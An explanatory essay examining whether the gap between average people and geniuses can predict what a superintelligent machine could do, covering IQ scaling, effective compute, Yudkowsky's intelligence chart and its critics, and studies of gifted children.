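# Can differences in human intelligence predict machine superintelligence?

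## What the comparison between people and models involves

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Because nobody has built one, people most often judge what it could do by reasoning from the difference between ordinary people and very clever ones.

One common argument is that a great physicist achieves things that a roomful of average people never would, so a machine as far beyond the physicist as the physicist is beyond the average person would achieve vastly more. Others draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that geniuses do not rule the world and many struggle to find a job, so a machine cleverer than any genius would not be all-powerful either.

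Russell Warne is a psychologist and the chief scientist of a company that sells an IQ test. In *Who is the smartest person in the world*, he says that very high scores predict real outcomes on average, but that beyond a certain level accomplishment depends on opportunity, training, persistence and luck.

Critics object that both inferences treat a model as if it were just a smarter person. A contributor to the online discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid* instead describes a single system that would combine skills now spread across many people and work on a great many tasks at once, whereas each person can do only one thing at a time. Some of this is already visible. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists recent work that people have done with frontier models (the most capable models of their time), including a proof about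 how the equations of fluid flow can break down, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. No single person has a comparable record. Yet *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which surveyed the evidence early in the year, found that leading systems still failed at some simple-looking tasks. A heise online news story about the survey, *AI Safety Report 2026*, gives counting objects as an example.

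### The inference in three premises

Set out in steps, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. People differ in intelligence along a scale, and a person's place on it goes with how much that person can achieve.
2. A machine can have a place on the same scale.
3. What holds between points inside the human range also holds beyond it.

The upward and downward versions both use all three premises, so anyone who rejects premise 2 or premise 3 has to reject both arguments. They differ in which pattern they extend past the top of the range. The upward version extends the large gap in achievement between the average person and the genius, while the downward version extends the genius's modest power over everybody else.

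An argument can fail and its conclusion still be true. Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", which is roughly what the sceptic says. But they base this on physical limits and on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, rather than on the careers of clever people.

### How an IQ score is made

For premise 1, most people have the IQ scale in mind. To build it, a test publisher gives the test to a norm group, a large sample that represents the population. The publisher counts each person's correct answers, ranks people within each age group, and gives each rank the value it would have on a normal curve (bell curve) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation, or SD, measures spread. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Someone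 who outscores 84 per cent of their age group gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98 per cent gets 130.

An IQ score is therefore a kind of rank, not a count of anything. If the organisers of a marathon threw away the finishing times and converted the finishing order to a bell curve in the same way, the winner would get the same score whether she won by a second or by an hour. IQ scores lose the same kind of information, and the argument about superintelligence needs it because that argument depends on *how much* more the people at the top can do.

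The IQ scale also has no natural zero. Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, puts IQ in the same class as Celsius temperature, where zero is a convention. It is therefore meaningless to call someone with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. Warne thinks that equal gaps in IQ represent equal differences in ability, so that the step from 80 to 90 matches the step from 110 to 120. Other specialists think the scores only rank people. The conversion from ranks to IQ scores cannot settle this, because it would produce a bell curve for any ability. Equal gaps in IQ mean equal gaps in ability only if the ability itself has a bell-shaped distribution, which is a further assumption.

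There are also very few people at the top of the scale. An IQ of 175 is five standard deviations above average, and by Warne's figures about one person in 3.5 million has an IQ that high. That is roughly 2,300 people in a world of eight billion.

The expected score of the single top scorer is the average size of the largest of *n* values drawn at random from a normal curve, where *n* is the number of people. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a technical guide to this standard statistical problem, gives an upper bound of √(2 ln *n*) SDs, which is about 6.75 for eight billion draws. The guide computes the expected maximum itself as 6.45 SDs for ten billion draws, and for eight billion it is about 6.4, an IQ of roughly 196. The figure of 6.3 SDs, which also circulates, is the level that one person in eight billion exceeds, not the expected maximum. Doubling the world's population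 would raise the expected maximum by only about a tenth of an SD.

Larger values don't describe any real person. Warne calculates in *What does an IQ of 200 mean* that a score of 200 would be 6.67 SDs above average and occur once in 76 billion people. Most of the famous scores above 200 come from an older method, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twenty-year-old scored 200 by this method, though such children are far more common than one in 76 billion.

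Real intelligence tests reach their limit well below the most intelligent people in the population. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes the top end of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a widely used test. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in its norm group scored 150 or more on any of its composite scales. The publisher later extended the scoring tables up to 210 with the help of 108 highly gifted children, but the highest full-scale IQ among them was 162, even on the extended tables. Full-scale scores above that extrapolate the curve beyond any child tested. The typical margin of error is about six points either way, so a test cannot distinguish a 160 from a 156.

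"An AI with an IQ of 300" cannot mean what "a person with an IQ of 130" means, because IQ ranks a person against other people and no rank corresponds to 300. Forecasters who use such numbers have to bring in another unit, usually computation, and convert.

### How a frontier model is made

Premise 2 places a machine on the scale, so the kind of machine matters. Developers train current frontier models in two stages, then add a third element when the models are in use.

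In pretraining, the first stage, the model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers with random values. The training program feeds it text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens, including much of the public internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the style of almost any writer, good or bad.

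Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of checks. It makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers towards those that scored well. This requires a way to score the result but, unlike pretraining, no worked solution for the model to copy.

The third ingredient is extra computation when the model answers. The model can write out lengthy working before giving its answer, or software can run many attempts in parallel and select among them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, dates the start of this method's era to September 2024. Bengio and colleagues also find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

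The same model performs differently depending on how much computation it is given, which is a problem for premise 2 however capable models are. People also do better with more time, but a testing session fixes the time, and nobody can run a thousand copies of a candidate and submit the best result. It is not obvious which amount of computation should determine the model's place on the scale.

The norm group is a second difficulty. An IQ score ranks a person against people drawn from the same population. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from any population, because laboratories design each release to improve on earlier ones, train on heavily overlapping texts, and tune their models to tests they know are coming. One can still give a model an IQ test and look up its score in the human table, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange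 Intelligence* that the result does not mean what it would mean for a person. On their account, the puzzles in an IQ test are at best a sign of some wider capacity "in one species", and nobody has shown that they indicate that capacity in anything else.

### Effective compute

Even if IQ has no clear meaning above the human range, computation can still be counted. But the raw number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a poor guide to performance, because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If this year's methods need a third as many operations as last year's to reach the same performance, a run using this year's methods counts as three times its actual size in last year's terms.

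Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They consider this conservative. They cite one estimate in which the algorithmic factor alone is six, which would double the total. At a factor of ten a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade.

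Unlike IQ, effective compute has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model has twice as much as another. But it measures what goes into building a model, while the argument about superintelligence concerns what the model can do. Genewein and colleagues leave open how capability depends on effective compute. If each step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth in compute every year raises capability by one step a year. If capability is instead proportional to effective compute, the same growth makes capability increase exponentially.

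### Competing standards for superintelligence

Authors also disagree about how far a system must surpass people to count as superintelligent. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in nearly every field that matters to them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both as examples of the habit of ranking all minds on a single scale.

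Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold for superintelligence. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" only for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They chose 2010 technology so that the experts could not build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel.

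How the everyday inferences apply depends on the standard chosen. Good's standard compares the machine with the cleverest individual, so data on individual differences are at least relevant. The DeepMind standard compares it with something the size of a research field or a large corporation, and a research field has no IQ. "Geniuses do not rule the world" is a fair point about Good's machine but a weaker one about the DeepMind machine, since large organisations of experts have changed the world a good deal. The upward inference has a similar problem, because a machine that outperforms every living mathematician individually may still fall well short of ten thousand of them working together.

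### What would support or damage each premise

Premise 1 is more plausible if achievement keeps rising with test scores up to the highest scores that tests can measure, and if one general ability explains much of the difference between people. It is less plausible if the relation flattens near the top, where luck and persistence might explain most of the differences in achievement.

Premise 2 depends on measurement invariance, which means that a test must measure the same thing in two populations before anyone can compare their scores. Evidence that models' abilities rise and fall together across tasks, as people's do, would support the premise but not establish it, because a shared pattern of correlations can have different causes in people and in models. The premise would be weakened if models' abilities stayed uneven while their average score rose, or if there were signs that models reach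 human scores by recalling similar questions from their training text.

Premise 3 can fail in either direction. If training on human text holds a model near the level of the people who wrote it, the upward inference fails because there is no machine far above the human range. If machines have passed the best human performers in some fields and kept improving, there are abilities beyond that range to reason about, and the question is whether the extra ability is still useful. The speed at which machines move from the level of the weakest human performer to that of the strongest also matters. Quick progress would suggest that the human range is a small part of a much larger one, and that the gap between an average person and a genius is a poor guide to the differences above it. If progress is slow, that would suggest that human differences are large even on a scale that includes machines, and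 that each further gap of the same size will take a great deal of computation.

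## The case that small differences between people foretell superintelligence

The best-known defenders of the upward inference start from how little separates a genius from anybody else, rather than from what geniuses have achieved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used to make the point in lectures with two drawings, which he describes in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. The first is a line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right, showing the range of minds that people meet in everyday life. The second is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the idiot right next to Einstein, and a long stretch of line beyond them.

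Yudkowsky measures distance on this line by how differently two brains are designed. The village idiot's brain has all the same parts as Einstein's, such as the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and the two have at most minor genetic differences. He says a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) gives a biological reason why people's brains are so alike in design. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Yudkowsky's reason is that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten parts working together, and each part was present in half the population. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or about one in a thousand, would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to build on, so complex machinery either spreads to nearly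 everyone or does not evolve at all. Einstein therefore could not have had much machinery that other people lack. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same model with the same engine, in slightly different sizes and sometimes with bits missing.

In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom puts machines on the same line. AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot. A few moments later it passes Edward Witten, a leading physicist. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom says. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks, had already argued that this would take people by surprise. Everything less capable than a dull human looks simply "dumb", so observers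 would not notice AI's progress from mouse to chimpanzee. AI would then cross the whole human range in perhaps a month.

### Room, power and speed

People who use the chart usually draw three conclusions from it, each of which needs a different premise: minds far more intelligent than the smartest human are possible, the extra intelligence would matter, and AI will cross the human range quickly.

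There is room above human intelligence only if the human brain falls well short of what a physical system can do. Bostrom supports this with engineering comparisons. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, and in computers they can travel at the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Speed and size are not enough for intelligence, since a machine also needs a good program. But they make it hard to believe that evolution happened to reach the highest intelligence possible.

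Bostrom has also argued that people are probably close to the *least* intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation, because they built one almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as any species was able to.

Neither argument depends on how much people differ from one another. Yudkowsky uses the narrow human range only to answer the objection that human variation puts an upper bound on intelligence. If everyone is a copy of one design, the best person shows how well that design can perform but provides no evidence about other designs.

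The conclusion that room for intelligence above the human level matters depends on the premise that greater intelligence will keep producing greater control over the world. The evidence for this premise comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees, not from the distance between the village idiot and Einstein.

The argument for a fast crossing assumes that if two brains are similar, anyone who can build a machine equal to one can soon build a machine equal to the other. This engineering premise is the weakest of the three.

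### Grace's rocket cars

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that anything follows about the speed of AI progress. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) describes the imaginary owner of a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look alike, but some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car at home, which is not quite as fast as the slowest rocket car. Because the rocket cars are so similar, he expects his own car to be very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

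He is mistaken because two equally slow cars can need very different amounts of work to become fast. A rocket car that is slow because of a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, and a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. The home-made car contains almost none of that work, so making it as fast would take a research programme. Getting from the first car that could do two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries.

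Likewise, the cleverest people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design. If so, a machine that performs like a badly impaired person would need more than a small repair to perform like a genius. Grace gives the extreme example of a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

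She also argues that intelligence would probably vary among people however hard it was to design a better brain. New harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection removes them. In the simplest textbook model, if a mutation arises at a rate *u* and reduces each carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, it settles at a frequency of about *u/s*. With *u* at one in 100,000 and *s* at 1 per cent, the frequency is one in 1,000. Many such mutations together would produce a lasting spread of ability. The size of the spread depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. The calculation does not include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so nobody can infer that difficulty from the spread.

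Grace accepts that the spread in human intelligence would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of a typical design improvement. She also accepts that a better understanding of why people differ might support a stronger conclusion. But she thinks the chance that harmful mutations alone could produce large differences is too high to ignore.

Yudkowsky's own account of biology strengthens her objection. If everyone has the same complex machinery, the differences between people must come from small things, and he names "bits missing" as one source. He also names differences in size, which would help his case because engineers can enlarge an artificial network without redesigning it. The chart doesn't show which source matters more.

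Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to defend the chart in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. He granted that mutations may explain why people differ, but argued that the gap between a mouse and an average person is surely still immensely greater than that between an average person and Einstein. This doesn't answer Grace, who can agree about both gaps and still deny that engineers will cross the smaller one in less time.

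*Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, an essay on an online forum, gets further by separating what people can do from how well they learn. Magnus Carlsen would beat the essay's author at chess blindfolded, but Carlsen has practised for hours a day since he was five and the author hardly at all. If practice accounts for much of the visible gap between people, their ability to learn may vary far less than their performance, and a machine that learned as well as an ordinary person might become an expert by practising faster. For the differences that practice does not explain, the essay accepts Grace's account, which compares people to a hundred identical machines, each with a different part broken. Some stop, some slow down, and some still work normally.

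A better reply is that an AI system that performs like the village idiot might itself be a good design with one fault. Bostrom has described two ways this could happen. Programmers might lack a single insight, so that finding it takes the system from well below human level to well above. Or a system might contain a general reasoner that improves for years without anyone noticing, because older specialised routines still give better answers, until the reasoner overtakes them. In both cases, most of the design work would be done before the system's performance showed it. But then the case for a fast crossing depends on facts about the machine, not on the similarity of human brains.

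Grace's objection doesn't affect the other two conclusions, and her account of mutations somewhat supports the claim that there is room for improvement. If everybody carries harmful mutations, no living person shows what the human design can do without them. Writers disagree about how much better it could be. *Two explanations* predicts that people with no faults would be extremely similar to one another. Alexander reports a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above the average. That figure assumes that the small effects of many genetic variants would keep adding up far outside the observed range.

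### What the line on the chart measures

When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's chart at a conference in 2006, he said that it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He blamed a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence. But Hofstadter may have been thinking of ability rather than brain design. Einstein's brain can be very similar in design to the village idiot's and still let him do far more.

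Alexander tried to find out which picture was right, but the answer depended on how he measured. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). Brain volume, a crude measure, didn't settle the question either. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 is almost as large as the gap of 550 between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brain.

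Alexander then considered whether the human range might really be enormous. His "Zoological IQ" scale gave mice 10 points, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50. It would spend three quarters of that time inside the human range. The numbers are made up, but they fitted Grace's finding, which had puzzled him, that computers took decades to get from the level of the worst human chess players to that of the best.

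There could be a lot of room above the human range even if that range is wide. Alexander compares people to whales, whose ancestors were about as big as horses. Once they had a body plan that could grow, whales became enormous fairly quickly, and two kinds of blue whale now differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. If brains are like that, intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. A machine might then take decades to get through the human range and still go far beyond it.

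Other critics deny that the line measures anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone listing every kind of mental task, weighting each one and combining the results into a single score. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model with different weights would give a completely different score. They also note that intelligence can't be graphed as growing exponentially without such a score. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a debate on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, objects to combining many separate mechanisms into "a global variable called 'intelligence'" and then adding the comic-book prefix "super". Aaronson answers that a concept is coherent if people would recognise an example when they saw one, and that superintelligence passes this test.

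In 2023, Alexander gave a fuller defence. He wrote that the argument for superintelligence only requires intelligence to be about as good a concept as ordinary ones such as strength, not a single substance in the brain or a precise quantity. Strength is fuzzy too. Grip and lifting power are different abilities that tend to go together, and nobody can say exactly how to weight them, but people still know what it means for a boxer to be stronger than a child.

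A fuzzy concept of intelligence can rank clear cases, which is enough for the conclusions about room and power. We can tell that an excavator is stronger than any weightlifter, and that it could be dangerous, without a unit of general strength. But the conclusion about speed also requires measuring distances, because it depends on the gap between the village idiot and Einstein being small compared with the gaps below it. We can't use a fuzzy concept to establish that one gap is a tenth the size of another.

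### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

The chimpanzee comparison avoids much of this trouble because its evidence is what two species have done. Bostrom compares Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) who had mastered about 200 symbols. He says their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is a little larger and perhaps has a few extra tricks in its wiring. About 250,000 generations separate each species from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so the changes must have been fairly minor. Yet those changes took humans from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. Chimpanzees are about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but their future depends more on what humans do than on what they do themselves.

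The number of generations is the best part of this argument, because it limits how much new machinery natural selection could have built. Yudkowsky's figure of 95 per cent shared genetic material is weaker evidence, because a small percentage of changed DNA can have large effects, just as one changed character can break a computer program.

The comparison with chimpanzees is also the standard reply to people who think intelligence confers little power. Yudkowsky asks why their argument, if sound, wouldn't also prove that humans can do no more than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no primate could reach the Moon.

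But history contains only one such transition, and people took a long time to benefit from it. Yudkowsky puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at roughly a hundred thousand years. For nearly all of that time, people with brains much like Einstein's hunted, gathered and made stone tools.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others who study cultural evolution therefore offer a different explanation. They argue that people took over the planet because they copy one another so accurately that useful discoveries outlive their discoverers and later generations can add to them, not because each person is a brilliant problem-solver. Henrich points to European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills wasted away despite eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. Both men were capable and had every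 reason to work out the preparation for themselves, but they didn't know the Aboriginal method.

In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

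Chollet had used a similar idea against superintelligence. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain would improve only one part of a very large system. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities.

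Yudkowsky answers the point about isolated children with the example of sight. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, but that doesn't mean the light contains the knowledge of how to see. Brains evolved to depend on conditions that were always present, and human children have always had other people around them. So cases of isolated children don't show how much of intelligence comes from outside the brain. This is a fair answer about children, but it doesn't address Burke and Wills, who grew up with a rich culture and lacked one particular piece of another culture's knowledge.

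His other example is the board game Go. Human knowledge of Go built up in the way Henrich describes, through masters, pupils and records of old games, and no one could rediscover enough of it alone to beat a professional. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned. Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation also developed without a teacher. But a Go program has exact rules, immediate results and millions of harmless attempts, while someone trying to find out whether a fern is poisonous has none of these. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without inherited culture where it can easily test its ideas, which covers parts of mathematics and programming but much less of medicine or politics.

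If Henrich is right, a small change in the mind still had a huge effect, so the comparison still partly supports the argument. But the lesson for machines is different, because on his account people gained power by crossing a threshold after which knowledge began to accumulate, and a species can cross that threshold only once. A further increase in individual brainpower might bring nothing comparable.

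A language model is unusual because it starts with much of human culture already absorbed. In 2014, Bostrom imagined a machine that reached roughly human level with the reading ability of a ten-year-old, then suddenly leapt ahead by reading the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks. Language models instead became capable by reading, so that particular leap is no longer available to them.

The cultural explanation also gives a reason to expect more from machines. If people's power comes from passing on knowledge, it is severely limited by how they do so. People talk slowly, forget, and die, and as Yudkowsky says in his reply for MIRI, every newborn has to start from scratch. A developer can copy a trained model in full. If one copy's discoveries could reach all the others as quickly as that, culture would accumulate much faster among machines than it ever has among people, even if no single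 copy were cleverer than a good scientist. Whether that happens depends on how well models can keep what they learn after training, which has little to do with where Einstein falls on a scale of intelligence.

### The case as Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome, and they attribute humanity's position to doing both across an unusually wide range of problems. They expect machines to do better for mostly physical and practical reasons: computer hardware is far faster than neurons, developers can copy a trained system at will, and a machine's memory and size need not be limited to what fits in a skull. These reasons support the claims about room and power, and they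 would hold even if the village idiot and Einstein were at opposite ends of the chart.

In 2025, a critic wrote that recent years had shown the "tiny gap" on Yudkowsky's chart to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, and put this down partly to youthful idealism. He later clarified that he meant the time AI takes to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, not the amount of space above Einstein. In his defence, he said that this stretch was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's models of 2024. Five years is short compared with the decades AI took to reach that level, but it is sixty times as long as the month he had suggested in 2008.

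## The case that the limits of very intelligent people foretell limits for machines

People who use Yudkowsky's chart look at the brains of geniuses, but many of their opponents look at geniuses' careers. They argue that if power grew in proportion to intelligence, the cleverest people alive would already have a great deal of it, and mostly they don't.

Chollet made this argument in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky answered. He accepted that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70. But he thought the relation broke down at higher scores, and saw no evidence that an IQ of 170 gave anyone a better chance of changing their field than an IQ of 130. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126 and James Watson, who helped discover DNA's structure, reported 124, and that plenty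 of mediocre scientists score as high. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. Mind Matters (2018), a news site, quotes the related point that billions of people have lived and none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own.

Two reported scores are weak evidence. Feynman's came from a school test that probably missed much of his ability, since as a student he was among the winners of the Putnam competition, a famously hard mathematics contest.

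Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) makes a similar case with humorous examples. Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. Einstein could have tried to force a cat into one, but his intelligence would not have helped. The smartest person Cegłowski had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a microchip. Cegłowski also cites Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s, in which soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the birds.

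Only one method failed against the emus, though. The authorities turned to bounties, and hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Cat owners also get cats into carriers every day. The chip designers are a better example, because no amount of cleverness can quickly replace an industrial economy.

In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of Chollet's essay. He wrote that people who changed history seldom did it through intelligence alone, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. But he didn't think we could learn much about machines from this, because a simulation of average people would speed up science if it had enough of them and ran fast enough.

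### Long-term strategy

Barak later made a more careful argument with Ben Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that machines will process information far better than people, and ask where this advantage is most useful. Other engineers can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can grade a chief executive's strategy for the next decade until the decade has passed, and customers, rivals and governments will react in ways that are hard to predict.

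The mathematics of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, shows why extra skill might stop paying. A forecast remains useful for a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, a forecaster whose initial error is a thousand times smaller gains only about ten days, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement buys another ten days. Companies and countries don't obey this equation exactly, and Barak and Edelman use the word "chaotic" loosely, but they expect the same pattern.

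They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage.

For evidence about people, they turn to Swedish army entrance tests, which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched with men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in SDs above the mean | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
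|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies on tests of cognitive skill but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw cognitive skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

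That test is too strict. Suppose the heads of large companies are the top one in a thousand men for career success, which would put them about 3.4 SDs above average. Their expected intelligence, in SDs above average, is 3.4 multiplied by the correlation between intelligence and success. A correlation of 0.25 gives 0.85, the figure in the table, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.7. An average of three SDs would require a correlation of almost 0.9, which would mean that luck, family and ambition could hardly matter. The Swedish scores therefore fit a weak relation between intelligence and leadership rather than none, and among chief executives the average score rises with the size of the company.

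A reader of the essay also objected to the division between short-term and long-term work, because science has strategists too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton set out an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, about twenty years before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the sceptics' case to humanity as a whole, rather than to individuals, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Humanity's power has grown enormously since the Stone Age with little change in human biology, so they attribute the growth to knowledge and technology. They see AI as one more such technology, and think the useful comparison is between AI and people assisted by AI.

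Barak and Edelman admit that chess is an awkward case for them, because a player with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They add that teams of people and programs regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since DeepMind released the chess program AlphaZero, presumably because the people had nothing left to contribute.

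Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess. In many tasks, they argue, unavoidable randomness limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Forecasting contests between people and machines can test the first prediction. If people are near the limit, machines should catch up with the best human forecasters and then stall. A clear and lasting lead for the machines would show that people were not near the limit.

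### What became of very able children

Psychologists have directly tested Chollet's claim about the top of the scale. Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow continued it at Vanderbilt University. The researchers gave the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children of 12 and 13. Very able children, who all get nearly everything right on an ordinary school test, differ widely on the SAT. A mathematics score of 390 out of 800 put a 13-year-old in about the top 1 per cent, while a few children scored over 700. The researchers have followed more than 5,000 participants, some for decades.

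Differences within the top 1 per cent predicted later achievement. In 2005, Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 1,975 participants about twenty years after the test. Higher scorers were more likely to have doctorates, patents, high incomes and tenure at leading universities. To test whether this was because high scorers got into better degree programmes, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow in 2008 compared participants whose highest degree was at the same level. Among these 1,586 people, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Another follow-up covered 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By 38, 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults.

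So Chollet was wrong that differences above an IQ of 130 stop mattering. But the study also shows that most very able people don't reach top positions. In 2014, Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell described 1,650 participants from the top 1 per cent, by then around 50 years old. Together they had 681 patents and 7,572 scholarly articles. Only 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3 per cent were top executives at famous or very large companies. Those rates are far above the population's, but more than nine in ten participants had reached neither position.

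The study can't fully separate ability from opportunity, because a high score at 13 can get a child into advanced classes and summer programmes.

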